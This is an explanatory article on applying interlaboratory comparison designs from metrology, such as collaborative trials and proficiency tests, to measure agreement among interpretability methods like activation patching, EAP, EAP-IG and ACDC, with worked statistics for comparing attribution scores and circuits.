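# Measuring agreement among interpretability methods with interlaboratory comparison designs

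## Interpretability methods and how laboratories compare measurements

Interpretability research tries to work out which inputs or internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers use many methods, which often give different answers about the same network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) looked for the parts of gpt2-small, a small language model from 2019, that let it name a year later than the one in a prompt. They varied the estimation method together with several other settings, such as how they resampled the prompts and pruned weak connections, and got many different sets of parts for the same model and task.

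Two laboratories can measure the lead in the same water and report different numbers. Metrology, the science of measurement, has study designs for finding out how much of the difference is due to chance and how much to the laboratory or its method. Nobody appears to have run a full study of this kind on interpretability methods. Single research groups have compared methods, but anything beyond that has only been proposed.

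Researchers dispute what the disagreement means. It may be ordinary measurement error, the methods may answer different questions, or the task may have no single correct answer. Some researchers would rather first test the methods on networks with deliberately built-in mechanisms. The dispute now matters in practice because the AI company Anthropic sees a growing need for monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

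### Attribution methods and circuits

A modern language model is a stack of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. Each of these components takes its input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. The model therefore forms a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another.

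An attribution method scores each input feature or internal component for its contribution to the model's output. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. A circuit discovery method scores or searches the model's graph and returns a circuit.

The standard example is indirect object identification. A competent model continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure this behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (its logit) for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". A large positive difference means that the model is much more likely to produce "Mary" than "John".

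Most methods also need a counterfactual input, an altered prompt that changes the answer but keeps nearly everything else the same. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer to "John" but preserves the sentence's length and grammar. Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupt.

### From patching to a circuit

Activation patching tests one component at a time. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and notes the logit difference, then runs the corrupt prompt and saves the component's activation, the list of numbers it puts out. A third run uses the clean prompt again with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the logit difference was 3 in the clean run and drops to 1 in the patched run, the component carries a good deal of the information about who gets the apple. For a single pair of prompts, Méloux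 and colleagues define the score of a component or edge $e$ as

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupt one, $M_e(\cdot)$ the value that $e$ takes on a given prompt, and $Y$ the output measure. The component in the example scores 1 − 3 = −2. Many earlier studies do the reverse and restore a clean activation inside a corrupt run, so two teams can report opposite signs for the same component even when their findings agree.

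Patching is one form of ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what changes. The choice of replacement affects what the experiment tests. For example, using activity from a prompt about two other people tests for somewhat different information than using activity from a prompt that only switches which name appears twice.

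Exact patching is slow. It takes two runs of the model for every edge and every prompt, and Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores only for indirect object identification in gpt2-small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the edges at once from a single forward and backward pass. The backward pass supplies the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as the input to each component changes. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the formula in Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, is

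$$\text{EAP}(u, v) = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot g_v(z_v)$$

The first factor is the clean activation of $u$, $a_u$, minus its corrupt activation, $a'_u$. The second, $g_v(z_v)$, is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the input of $v$, evaluated at that input's value on the clean prompt, $z_v$. The dot product of the two is the predicted fall in the measure if the corrupt value were sent along the edge from $u$ to $v$. An edge that supports the right answer therefore scores positive, whereas it scores negative in the patching formula.

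The prediction assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupt one, and often it doesn't. Suppose an edge's activation raises the output measure one for one until the activation reaches 1, and has no effect above that. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one, real patching lowers the measure by 1. But the gradient at the clean value is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

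EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) repairs this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points along the straight line from the corrupt value to the clean one:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u, v) = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v\left(z'_v + \tfrac{k}{m}(z_v - z'_v)\right)$$

Here $z'_v$ is the input of $v$ on the corrupt prompt. On the made-up edge, the gradient is 1 over the lower half of the line and 0 over the upper half. With many steps, the average gradient comes to one half, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, the true effect. EAP-IG needs $m$ gradient computations, whereas EAP needs one. The name EAP-IG also covers more than one method. Méloux and colleagues test one version that interpolates between the two inputs and another that interpolates between internal activations.

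To turn edge scores into a circuit, researchers average them over many prompts, choose a cut-off and may also require that the remaining edges connect. Edges just above and just below the cut-off may have almost the same score, so small score changes from a slightly different set of prompts can change which edges the circuit includes.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) searches for a circuit instead of scoring edges. It starts from the full graph and considers the edges one by one, permanently removing an edge if the task measure stays within a chosen tolerance of its full-model value without it. ACDC uses no linear approximation, but it requires a run of the model for each candidate edge. The search is also greedy, so its decision about a later edge can depend on which edges it has already removed.

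A learned mask is a third route. The researcher attaches an adjustable dial to every component and trains the dials by gradient descent, leaving the model itself alone. In IBCircuit, a method in the library that Seth and colleagues built, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$$

The first term favours dial settings that preserve task performance, the second pushes as many dials as possible towards off, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the trade-off between them. IBCircuit needs no corrupt prompts. It works on individual neurons by default, whereas ACDC keeps or removes edges, so anyone comparing their circuits must first convert them to the same units.

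### Faithfulness

Researchers judge a finished circuit mainly by its faithfulness: how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. Méloux and colleagues measure this as circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer departs from the model's:

$$\text{CE}(C, f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f_C(x) \neq f(x)]$$

$D$ is the set of prompts, $f(x)$ is the full model's answer to prompt $x$, and $f_C(x)$ is the answer with only the circuit $C$ intact. The bracket equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. A circuit that changes the answer on 12 prompts out of 100 has an error of 0.12, and a lower error means a more faithful circuit. Because the error compares the circuit's answers with the full model's rather than with the correct ones, a perfectly faithful circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes.

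Circuit error ignores confidence. A model that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.95 and a circuit that gives it 0.51 count as agreeing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence picks up the difference by comparing the full probability distributions over possible next tokens $t$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_f \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_t P_f(t) \log \frac{P_f(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and researchers average it over the prompts. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, the two measures were closely correlated.

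Neither measure is enough to identify a circuit, because the full model, treated as its own circuit, scores a perfect zero on both. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the circuit's size. The choice of ablation also matters. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which switching the kind of ablation reversed the ranking of discovery methods.

### The vocabulary of measurement

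Metrologists begin by specifying the measurand, which the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". They often need to state the conditions as well as the object and property. In the vocabulary's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, so a reading taken at 23 °C needs a correction because the rod has expanded.

"The importance of this attention head for indirect object identification" is about as well defined as the length of a rod at no stated temperature. Méloux and colleagues offer a sharper version, the average patching score over a joint distribution of clean and corrupt prompts:

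$$\mu_e = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p(x, x_{\text{corr}}) \, S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of drawing a given pair of prompts. Changing those probabilities, for example by corrupting the prompts in another way, changes the measurand. Metrologists call the vagueness that remains in any definition of a measurand definitional uncertainty. JCGM treats it as the minimum uncertainty that any measurement of a given measurand can achieve, however good the instrument.

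The international standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO, 2023) defines trueness as the closeness of the average of many results to a true or accepted reference value, and precision as the closeness of the results to one another. A method can have either without the other. For example, EAP would give the made-up edge with the ceiling a score of zero every time, which is perfect precision but poor trueness.

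Assessing trueness requires an accepted reference value, and ISO allows several kinds. One kind comes from theory or established principle. Its closest equivalent in interpretability is a reference model, a network whose makers know its mechanism because they built it in. Another kind is a consensus value, an estimate that combines several teams' results.

Precision depends on what the experimenters hold fixed. Repeatability is the spread of results when one team repeats one method under the same conditions within a short time. Reproducibility is the spread when different teams measure the same thing. ISO's definition of reproducibility requires every laboratory to use the same method, while JCGM's allows the procedures to differ. In interpretability, the spread between teams that all run EAP-IG may have different causes from the spread between teams that each run a favourite method. A reproducibility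 figure is therefore of little use without a statement of whether the method varied.

### Matching the two fields

The terms carry over as follows.

| In the laboratory | In interpretability |
|---|---|
| Sample | A model together with a task |
| Procedure | An attribution or circuit discovery method, with its settings |
| Laboratory | A research team |
| Repeat | A new random seed or a fresh resample of the prompts |

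Giving every participant the same sample is the easy part of comparing interpretability methods, because a model file can be copied perfectly. Organisers of laboratory studies have to work hard to make sure that every participant gets the same material.

Running EAP twice on the same prompts with the same settings should give essentially the same scores, so a spread near zero would not show how far to trust them. *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies* (Horwitz, 1994), a set of recommendations from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), requires a repeat to start from the very beginning, with the removal of a new portion from the sample. Putting one dissolved portion through the instrument several times measures only the instrument's precision.

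Drawing a new set of prompts is like taking a new portion of the material, while pruning the same saved scores twice is like rereading the instrument. Méloux and colleagues meet the standard by resampling their prompts with replacement to draw 100 datasets and rerunning the whole discovery pipeline on each.

Studies can disagree even when they repeat their measurements properly. Seth and colleagues describe the circuits produced by EAP and related methods as highly stable across resamples, while Méloux and colleagues find circuits from the same family of methods highly unstable. This may be partly because Seth and colleagues' library records scores for whole components or neurons, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare sets of edges, which are much finer units and leave more room for mismatch.

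### Three kinds of comparison study

The term "round robin" often refers to any study in which several teams independently measure the same items. Horwitz disliked the term as too vague, and it does cover designs with different purposes.

In a collaborative trial, every laboratory follows one written protocol and applies one method to identical samples. Horwitz calls this a method-performance study, and IUPAC, in its later glossary entry *method performance study*, likewise advises against the term "collaborative study". The trial examines the method, usually by measuring its precision within and among laboratories. Horwitz says meaningful statistics require at least five laboratories and cites IUPAC guidelines that call for eight. In an interpretability version, eight teams would run EAP-IG on gpt2-small with the same instructions and prompts. Any variation among teams beyond that seen in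 each team's own repeated runs would come from gaps in the instructions, differences in software, or mistakes.

A proficiency test assesses laboratories, each using the method of its choice. The organisers compare each laboratory's result with those of the others or with an assigned value. Horwitz warns against judging a laboratory on one sample, since about one result in twenty will fall more than two standard deviations from the mean by chance. The same caution would apply to ranking interpretability teams on a single model and task. Setting the assigned value is a harder problem. Organisers can add a known amount of lead to a bottle of water, but nobody knows the correct answer for an ordinary language model.

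Key comparisons deal with a version of that problem. They take place between national metrology institutes, which maintain each country's measurement standards, and no better laboratory exists to supply the answer. The comparisons serve a 1999 arrangement between the institutes. OECD's *BIPM review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* describes this arrangement as the framework through which the institutes demonstrate that their standards are equivalent. The BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, reserves key comparisons for laboratories with the highest technical competence and experience.

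A key comparison normally yields a reference value and degrees of equivalence, which express how far each institute's result lies from that value. In exceptional cases, the experts may decide that a reference value is not appropriate, and the institutes then report only how far each pair of standards agrees. A draft revision of the guide to comparisons, which the BIPM hosts, quotes the arrangement's provision for this. Reporting only pairwise agreement may suit interpretability better than the normal procedure, at least until someone can say what the right circuit for a task is.

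All these designs assume that each measurement is a single number, but a circuit is a set of parts. ISO's standard covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, such as the patching score of one edge or a circuit error. A circuit is more like the sequence of amino acids in a protein, which JCGM lists as a nominal property, meaning one that has no magnitude and cannot strictly be measured. Horwitz also allows a study's data to be decisions such as present or absent. On that reading, a circuit is a list of yes-or-no decisions, one for each edge, and comparing two circuits means comparing two such lists.

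## Statistics for agreement between attributions and between circuits

Two circuits that each keep 1% of a model's edges agree on at least 98% of the edges, because both leave out nearly all of them. Counting matching decisions is therefore of little use, and researchers need statistics that focus on the edges that at least one circuit keeps. Attribution scores are harder to compare because they have an order, a sign and a size, and two methods can match on one of these and differ on the others.

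### Comparing scores

Suppose two methods score the same five attention heads (the numbers are made up):

| Head | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6 |
| B | −0.6 | 4 |
| C | 0.4 | 5 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 | 2 |

Ranked by size, ignoring sign, the heads come out as A, B, C, D, E on method 1 and A, C, B, E, D on method 2. Spearman's correlation compares the two sets of ranks. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ as the gap between the two ranks of item $i$, it is

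$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four heads differ by one place, so $\rho$ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of items instead. If $n_c$ pairs come in the same order on both lists and $n_d$ in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Eight of the ten pairs match and two don't, so $\tau$ = 0.6. Both statistics run from −1 to 1 and average zero for unrelated rankings.

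Some studies report the share of pairs in the same order, which is 80% here. Without ties, this share equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so its chance level is 50%. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods for tracing a model's output back to its training documents. They suggest that different kinds of method perform similarly because the methods agree about which of two documents matters more, rather than about the full ranking. Part of that contrast may come from the difference in scale, since a Kendall correlation of 0.4 and a pairwise agreement of 70% describe the same result.

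Both correlations weight the bottom of the list as heavily as the top. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in gpt2-small, and most of them matter little for any one task. The order of thousands of near-zero scores is mostly noise, which can lower the correlation even if two methods agree about every edge that matters.

Top-k statistics look only at the $k$ items with the largest scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define several of them, based on interviews with data scientists. With $T_a$ and $T_b$ as the two top-k sets, the main three are

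$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{rank}_a(s) = \text{rank}_b(s)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{sign}_a(s) = \text{sign}_b(s)\}|}{k}$$

For the top three heads in the example, these come to 1, 1/3 and 2/3. A single change can greatly lower rank agreement. The lists (A, B, C, D, E) and (F, A, B, C, D) share four of five items but score zero, because the new item at the top pushes everything else down one place. Sign agreement means little if one method can only give positive scores. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that this is true of two of the four methods they tested on images.

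Feature agreement also depends heavily on the number of items to choose from. Two random top-k lists drawn from $n$ items share $k/n$ of their entries on average. On one dataset, Krishna and colleagues took the top five of seven features. Two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average, and any two lists must share at least 60%.

Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off. It compares the top $d$ entries at every depth $d$ and gives deeper comparisons less weight:

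$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

$A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ entries that both lists contain, and the persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall. The five-head lists differ only at depths two and four. Their overlap is 0.94 with $p$ = 0.9 and 0.86 with $p$ = 0.5, so an overlap value can't be interpreted without its $p$. The average depth under these weights is $1/(1-p)$, which is ten for $p$ = 0.9. That is too shallow for a circuit of a thousand edges, where $p$ = 0.999 would suit better.

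Ties can distort the measured agreement more than any of these choices. Corsi and Urbano (2024) show in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that breaking ties by item label inflates the similarity, because the tied items then appear in the same order on both lists. They derive a version of rank-biased overlap that averages over every possible order of the tied items.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, encountered the same problem with attention heads. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logic proofs, and compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. When the software broke ties by head number, the heads on both networks' top-ten lists made up 0.67 of all the heads on either list. When it broke ties at random, the figure was 0.03, although the circuits and scores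 had not changed.

### Correlation, signs and units

Two methods can disagree even when their scores correlate perfectly. Suppose one method gives three edges the scores 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Each of the second method's scores is 2.5 lower than the first's, so every correlation between them is exactly 1. But according to the second method, two of the three edges work against the right answer. Conversely, identical findings from patching and EAP can have a correlation of −1, because the two methods use opposite sign conventions.

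Researchers also have to say whether they rank by signed or absolute scores. In the five-head example, using signed scores moves head B from second place to last on method 1 and lowers Spearman's correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. Both choices are valid, but they serve different purposes. Schoenegger and Roth explain that, in the training-data setting, ranking by absolute scores finds the most influential documents, while ranking by signed scores finds the most helpful ones.

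The sizes of two methods' scores can be compared only if the scores are in the same units. Patching, EAP and EAP-IG scores are all changes in the output measure, such as a logit difference. After aligning the signs, a researcher can subtract one method's score from another's for each edge and report the average difference and its spread. LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods for input features, can't be compared this way because LIME reports the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted around one input, while SHAP values add up to the predicted probability. The values of a learned mask can't either, because they are not in units of the output.

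Normalising scores puts them on a common scale but can't make them measure the same thing. Dividing by the largest score makes the others depend on a single edge, which may be an outlier. Subtracting the mean moves the zero point, which changes the signs of some scores.

Normalising each prompt's scores separately can change the ranking of edges by average score. Suppose edge A scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on another, while edge B scores 2 and 1. A has the higher raw average, 2 against 1.5. If the researcher first divides each prompt's scores by the largest score on that prompt, B ranks higher, with an average of 0.75 against 0.5 for A.

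### Overlap between circuits

The usual statistic for two sets is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Its weakness is that large circuits overlap by accident. Suppose two circuits are independent random draws, each holding a share $d$ of a model's $N$ edges. An edge lands in both with probability $d^2$, so they share about $d^2N$ edges. Together they cover $dN + dN - d^2N$ edges. Dividing the first by the second gives

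$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d^2N}{2dN - d^2N} = \frac{d}{2-d}$$

For circuits of different densities $d_1$ and $d_2$, it is $d_1d_2/(d_1+d_2-d_1d_2)$.

The formula is an approximation because it divides one average by another. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives an exact version for small sets, based on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For two random top-ten lists from gpt2-small's 144 attention heads, the exact value is 0.038 and the approximation is 0.036. The same distribution also gives a significance test, since two random lists would share three or more heads (a Jaccard index of at least 0.18) only about 2% of the time.

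Counts from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* illustrate the correction for chance. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched gpt2-small for two circuits for indirect object identification that overlap as little as possible. They found one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289, which are 3.56% and 3.97% of the model's 32,491 edges. If each circuit's edges were chosen independently at random, the two would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491) out of a union of 2,401, giving a Jaccard index of 1.9%. The circuits in fact share 96 edges out of a union of 2,351, giving an index of 4.1%.

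This overlap of 96 is small, but it is about twice the chance value of 46 and more than seven standard deviations above it, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

That calculation assumes that every edge is equally likely to be drawn, which can overstate the agreement. If both searches drew only from the same half of the graph, chance would predict about 92 shared edges, and 96 would be unremarkable. Sheng and Fu use a stricter baseline that samples groups of connections according to their scores. For their ordinary and 75%-sparse networks, the observed overlap was 0.163 and the baseline was 0.155.

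Circuit size matters just as much when comparing overlaps, because a lower overlap between smaller circuits can be further above chance. An overlap of 0.5 between circuits that each hold 1% of a model's edges is 100 times the 0.005 expected by chance, while an overlap of 0.8 between circuits that each hold 30% of its nodes is only 4.5 times the expected 0.18.

The ratio isn't a fair measure either, since a perfect match at 30% density would be only 5.7 times chance. An alternative is to rescale the index to $(J - J_{\text{chance}})/(1 - J_{\text{chance}})$, so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. The larger circuits then again score higher, at 0.76 against 0.50. The two corrections rank the pairs differently, so neither gives a ranking that holds across sizes. Nodes and edges also aren't interchangeable, because two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

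Real results show the same pattern. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on fresh samples of a copying task, using Pythia, a family of open language models. The average overlap between runs was 0.795 for the smallest model, whose circuits kept 31% of the edges, and 0.385 for the largest, whose circuits kept 2.8%. Measured by raw overlap, discovery is half as repeatable in the large model, but that model's overlap is about 27 times the value expected by chance, compared with about 4 times for the small model.

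Chance can also account for most of a high index. Seth and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.83 between repeated circuits for Llama-3.2-1B, but those circuits keep 371 of 528 components, and random circuits of that size would score 0.54. When Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction on one network, they got 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size.

The index is also a problem when circuits differ in size, because it can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one scores 0.01. It helps to also report containment, the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one includes.

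Averaging over circuits of different sizes can reverse a conclusion. Mahale turned circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges into short written claims about how the model works, and counted how often two circuits led to different claims. Over all sizes, pairs of discovered circuits led to different claims more often than pairs of random ones (73% against 68%). Among circuits of equal size, they did so less often (27% against 42%).

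### More than two methods

Krippendorff's alpha summarises agreement among any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. *PAGAN* (2019), a paper on video annotation, points out that alpha can handle any type of data and tolerates missing values. Tolerating missing values would help in a study where some methods can't score every component.

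Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater and used alpha to test whether a faithfulness measure ranked attribution methods consistently across images. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) does the same but first converts the scores to ranks, so differences in units don't affect the result. In a comparison of circuits, the raters would be the methods or teams, and the items would be edges, each marked as in or out of the circuit.

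Suppose three methods each pick 30 edges out of 1,000. All three pick the same 10, and each also picks 20 that no other method picks. Any two methods agree on 96% of the edges, so $D_o$ is 0.04. Shuffling all the decisions would give a $D_e$ of 0.058, so alpha is only 0.31. Alpha is much lower than the raw agreement because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance when every method leaves out most edges.

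Alpha can still mislead. If three closely related methods, such as EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, agree with one another, alpha may obscure a fourth method's disagreement with all three. The table of pairwise values would show this disagreement. Alpha also treats edges as separate items, although the edges of a circuit often have to connect.

Consistency alone cannot show that a method works, because a method that returned the same circuit for every task would score perfectly on repeated runs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes this point and therefore reports a check on faithfulness alongside its overlap results.

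### Structural and functional agreement

Structural agreement means that two circuits contain the same parts. Functional agreement means that they give the same outputs when researchers ablate everything outside them. The simplest measure is the share of prompts on which the two circuits give the same answer:

$$A(C_1, C_2) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{1}[f_{C_1}(x) = f_{C_2}(x)]$$

A circuit can agree with a model's behaviour but not with a reference list of components. Seth and colleagues tested CD-T, a discovery method that tracks the relevant part of each activation forward through the model, on indirect object identification in gpt2-small. Its circuit recovered 89% of the behaviour under patching and all of it under zero ablation. Yet its top 15 components included none of the 15 attention heads they took from the original hand analysis of the task. The comparison is a little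 harsh, since 12 of CD-T's top 15 components were MLP layers and the reference list contained only attention heads.

Functional agreement between two circuits follows partly from their agreement with the full model. They can differ on a prompt only if at least one of them departs from the model, so their disagreement can't exceed the sum of their circuit errors. If each has an error of 0.05, they must agree on at least 90% of the prompts, whatever edges they contain. Testing the circuits on fresh prompts is more informative because their errors can be larger there.

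Accuracy also produces agreement by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the two accuracies. In Mahale's experiments, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. As the circuits grew, raw agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.92, while kappa never exceeded 0.05.

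Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, which is convincing for the small circuits. But the largest circuits are right on about 95% of prompts, so a low kappa between them means only that their few mistakes fall on different prompts. Kappa is undefined for the two circuits of Chen and colleagues because both answer every prompt correctly, which makes it zero divided by zero.

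A more demanding test is whether one method's circuit passes another method's faithfulness test. Seth and colleagues use a normalised score that suits this purpose:

$$F(C) = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

The $y$ values are the output measure for the circuit alone and for the full model on corrupt and clean prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupt run. Some software clips the score to between 0 and 1, which can hide a reversal. One circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had a logit difference of −0.57, against 1.69 for the full model, so it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Its score was −0.35, which clipping would have changed to 0.

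Researchers cross-test two circuits by testing circuit $i$ with the same prompts and ablation used to test circuit $j$. Let $F_{ij}$ be circuit $i$'s score on this test and $F_{jj}$ be circuit $j$'s score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cross-tests circuits for variants of the same task and reports the shortfall, $F_{jj} - F_{ij}$, next to the noise from resampling.

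A test of whether circuits transfer between sets of inputs has to run in both directions. In the largest Pythia model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, so they could include more of the components needed for common words.

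Researchers also need to say exactly which edges they leave intact. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, rather than only the edges the method selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### The minimum to report

Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state which graph they report, how they extracted it, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline. The statistics themselves depend on what is under comparison:

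| Comparison | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Scores | Spearman's correlation; top-k feature and sign agreement, with $k$, the number of items and the chance value; the average difference, if the units match |
| Two circuits | Both sizes, the size of the full graph, the number of shared parts, the Jaccard index and its chance value |
| Three or more circuits | All the pairwise values, and alpha |
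| Function | Each circuit's faithfulness and the ablation used; agreement on fresh prompts, with kappa; cross-tests in both directions |

A report with room for only one line should give the sizes of the two circuits, the number of parts they share and the size of the full graph. Readers can compute the Jaccard index and its chance value from these four numbers, but they can't recover the numbers from the index.

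## The view that disagreement is measurement error that a round robin can estimate

Suppose two teams look for a circuit for the same task, and their circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.6. Whether that is a serious disagreement depends on how much each team's circuit changes when the team repeats its own work (repeatability) and how much careful teams usually differ (reproducibility). On one view of the dispute, researchers should estimate both before they look for a deeper explanation. Until they do, a score isn't a measurement, because nobody can tell whether a different score from another team contradicts it.

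ASTM, an American standards organisation, requires every test method to come with a statement of its repeatability and reproducibility, according to *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine the Precision of a Test Method* (2023). A laboratory can't work out reproducibility on its own, because its habits and equipment bias all its results in the same direction.

In a recent example, *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment*, Sipkens, Perez Calderon and colleagues (2024) sent filter paper from a single lot to 16 laboratories, which measured how well one to five layers of it stopped fine particles. Laboratories that got a low result for one layer usually got low results for several layers too. In most of the tests, the laboratories differed by significantly more than their own repeat readings could explain. Metrologists call this excess "dark uncertainty"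 because no single laboratory can see it in its own data.

In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues come closest to this view. They treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation and want researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are. Because they were one group, they could measure the effect of new prompts and settings but not the effect of a different team, which a round robin would also measure.

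### The standard design

In ISO's basic design, organisers send samples of several materials to $p$ laboratories, and each laboratory measures every material $n$ times by the same written method. If the material is a model and task, the measured result could be the EAP-IG score of a named edge.

ISO counts each combination of operator, equipment and site as one laboratory, so a single site can supply several laboratories. By the same logic, a large company could enter several teams if each wrote its own code, but teams that all run the same script would count as one.

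Operators should treat each repeat as a new material and shouldn't discard results that look inconsistent. If earlier results might influence later ones, ISO suggests coding the samples so that operators don't know which are repeats. Interpretability researchers would need a similar precaution, because many of them know which attention heads in gpt2-small earlier papers linked to indirect object identification. Organisers could shuffle the heads within each layer, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and match the results to the original heads once the teams return them.

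ASTM recommends 30 or more laboratories but accepts that this is often impractical. It forbids a final precision statement based on fewer than six, and advises starting with at least eight in case some drop out. It also asks for at least three materials, and says that adding laboratories and materials is a better use of extra effort than adding repeats.

According to ISO's planning figures, an estimate of the reproducibility standard deviation from five laboratories with three repeats each can easily be 58% too high or too low if the true value is twice the repeatability standard deviation. A fourth repeat at each laboratory reduces this error only to 57%, whereas doubling the number of laboratories reduces it to 39%.

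### The model and its variances

ISO's statistical model splits each result into three parts:

$$y = m + B + e$$

Here $m$ is the general mean for the material, $B$ is the laboratory's deviation from that mean, and $e$ is the random error of a single repeat. The analysis estimates how much $B$ varies between laboratories and how much $e$ varies within them.

Let $\bar{y}_i$ be the average of team $i$'s repeats, $s_i$ their standard deviation, and $\bar{y}$ the average over all teams. The repeatability variance is the average of the variances within teams:

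$$s_r^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i s_i^2$$

The variance of the team averages is

$$s_{\bar{y}}^2 = \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_i (\bar{y}_i - \bar{y})^2$$

Team averages would differ a little even if all the teams worked identically, because an average of $n$ repeats still carries a random error with variance $s_r^2/n$. Subtracting that amount leaves the between-laboratory variance:

$$s_L^2 = s_{\bar{y}}^2 - \frac{s_r^2}{n}$$

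When the teams agree very well, this can come out slightly negative, and the analyst then sets it to zero. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two components:

$$s_R^2 = s_L^2 + s_r^2$$

Before relying on these figures, the analyst looks for results that don't belong with the rest. Two statistics named after the statistician John Mandel help with this:

$$h_i = \frac{\bar{y}_i - \bar{y}}{s_{\bar{y}}} \qquad k_i = \frac{s_i}{s_r}$$

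A large positive or negative $h$ means a team's average is far from the others', which suggests a systematic difference in how the team works. A large $k$ means the team's repeats vary more than other teams' do, which suggests carelessness or an occasional mistake. A very small $k$ can also be a bad sign, since heavy rounding makes repeats look alike.

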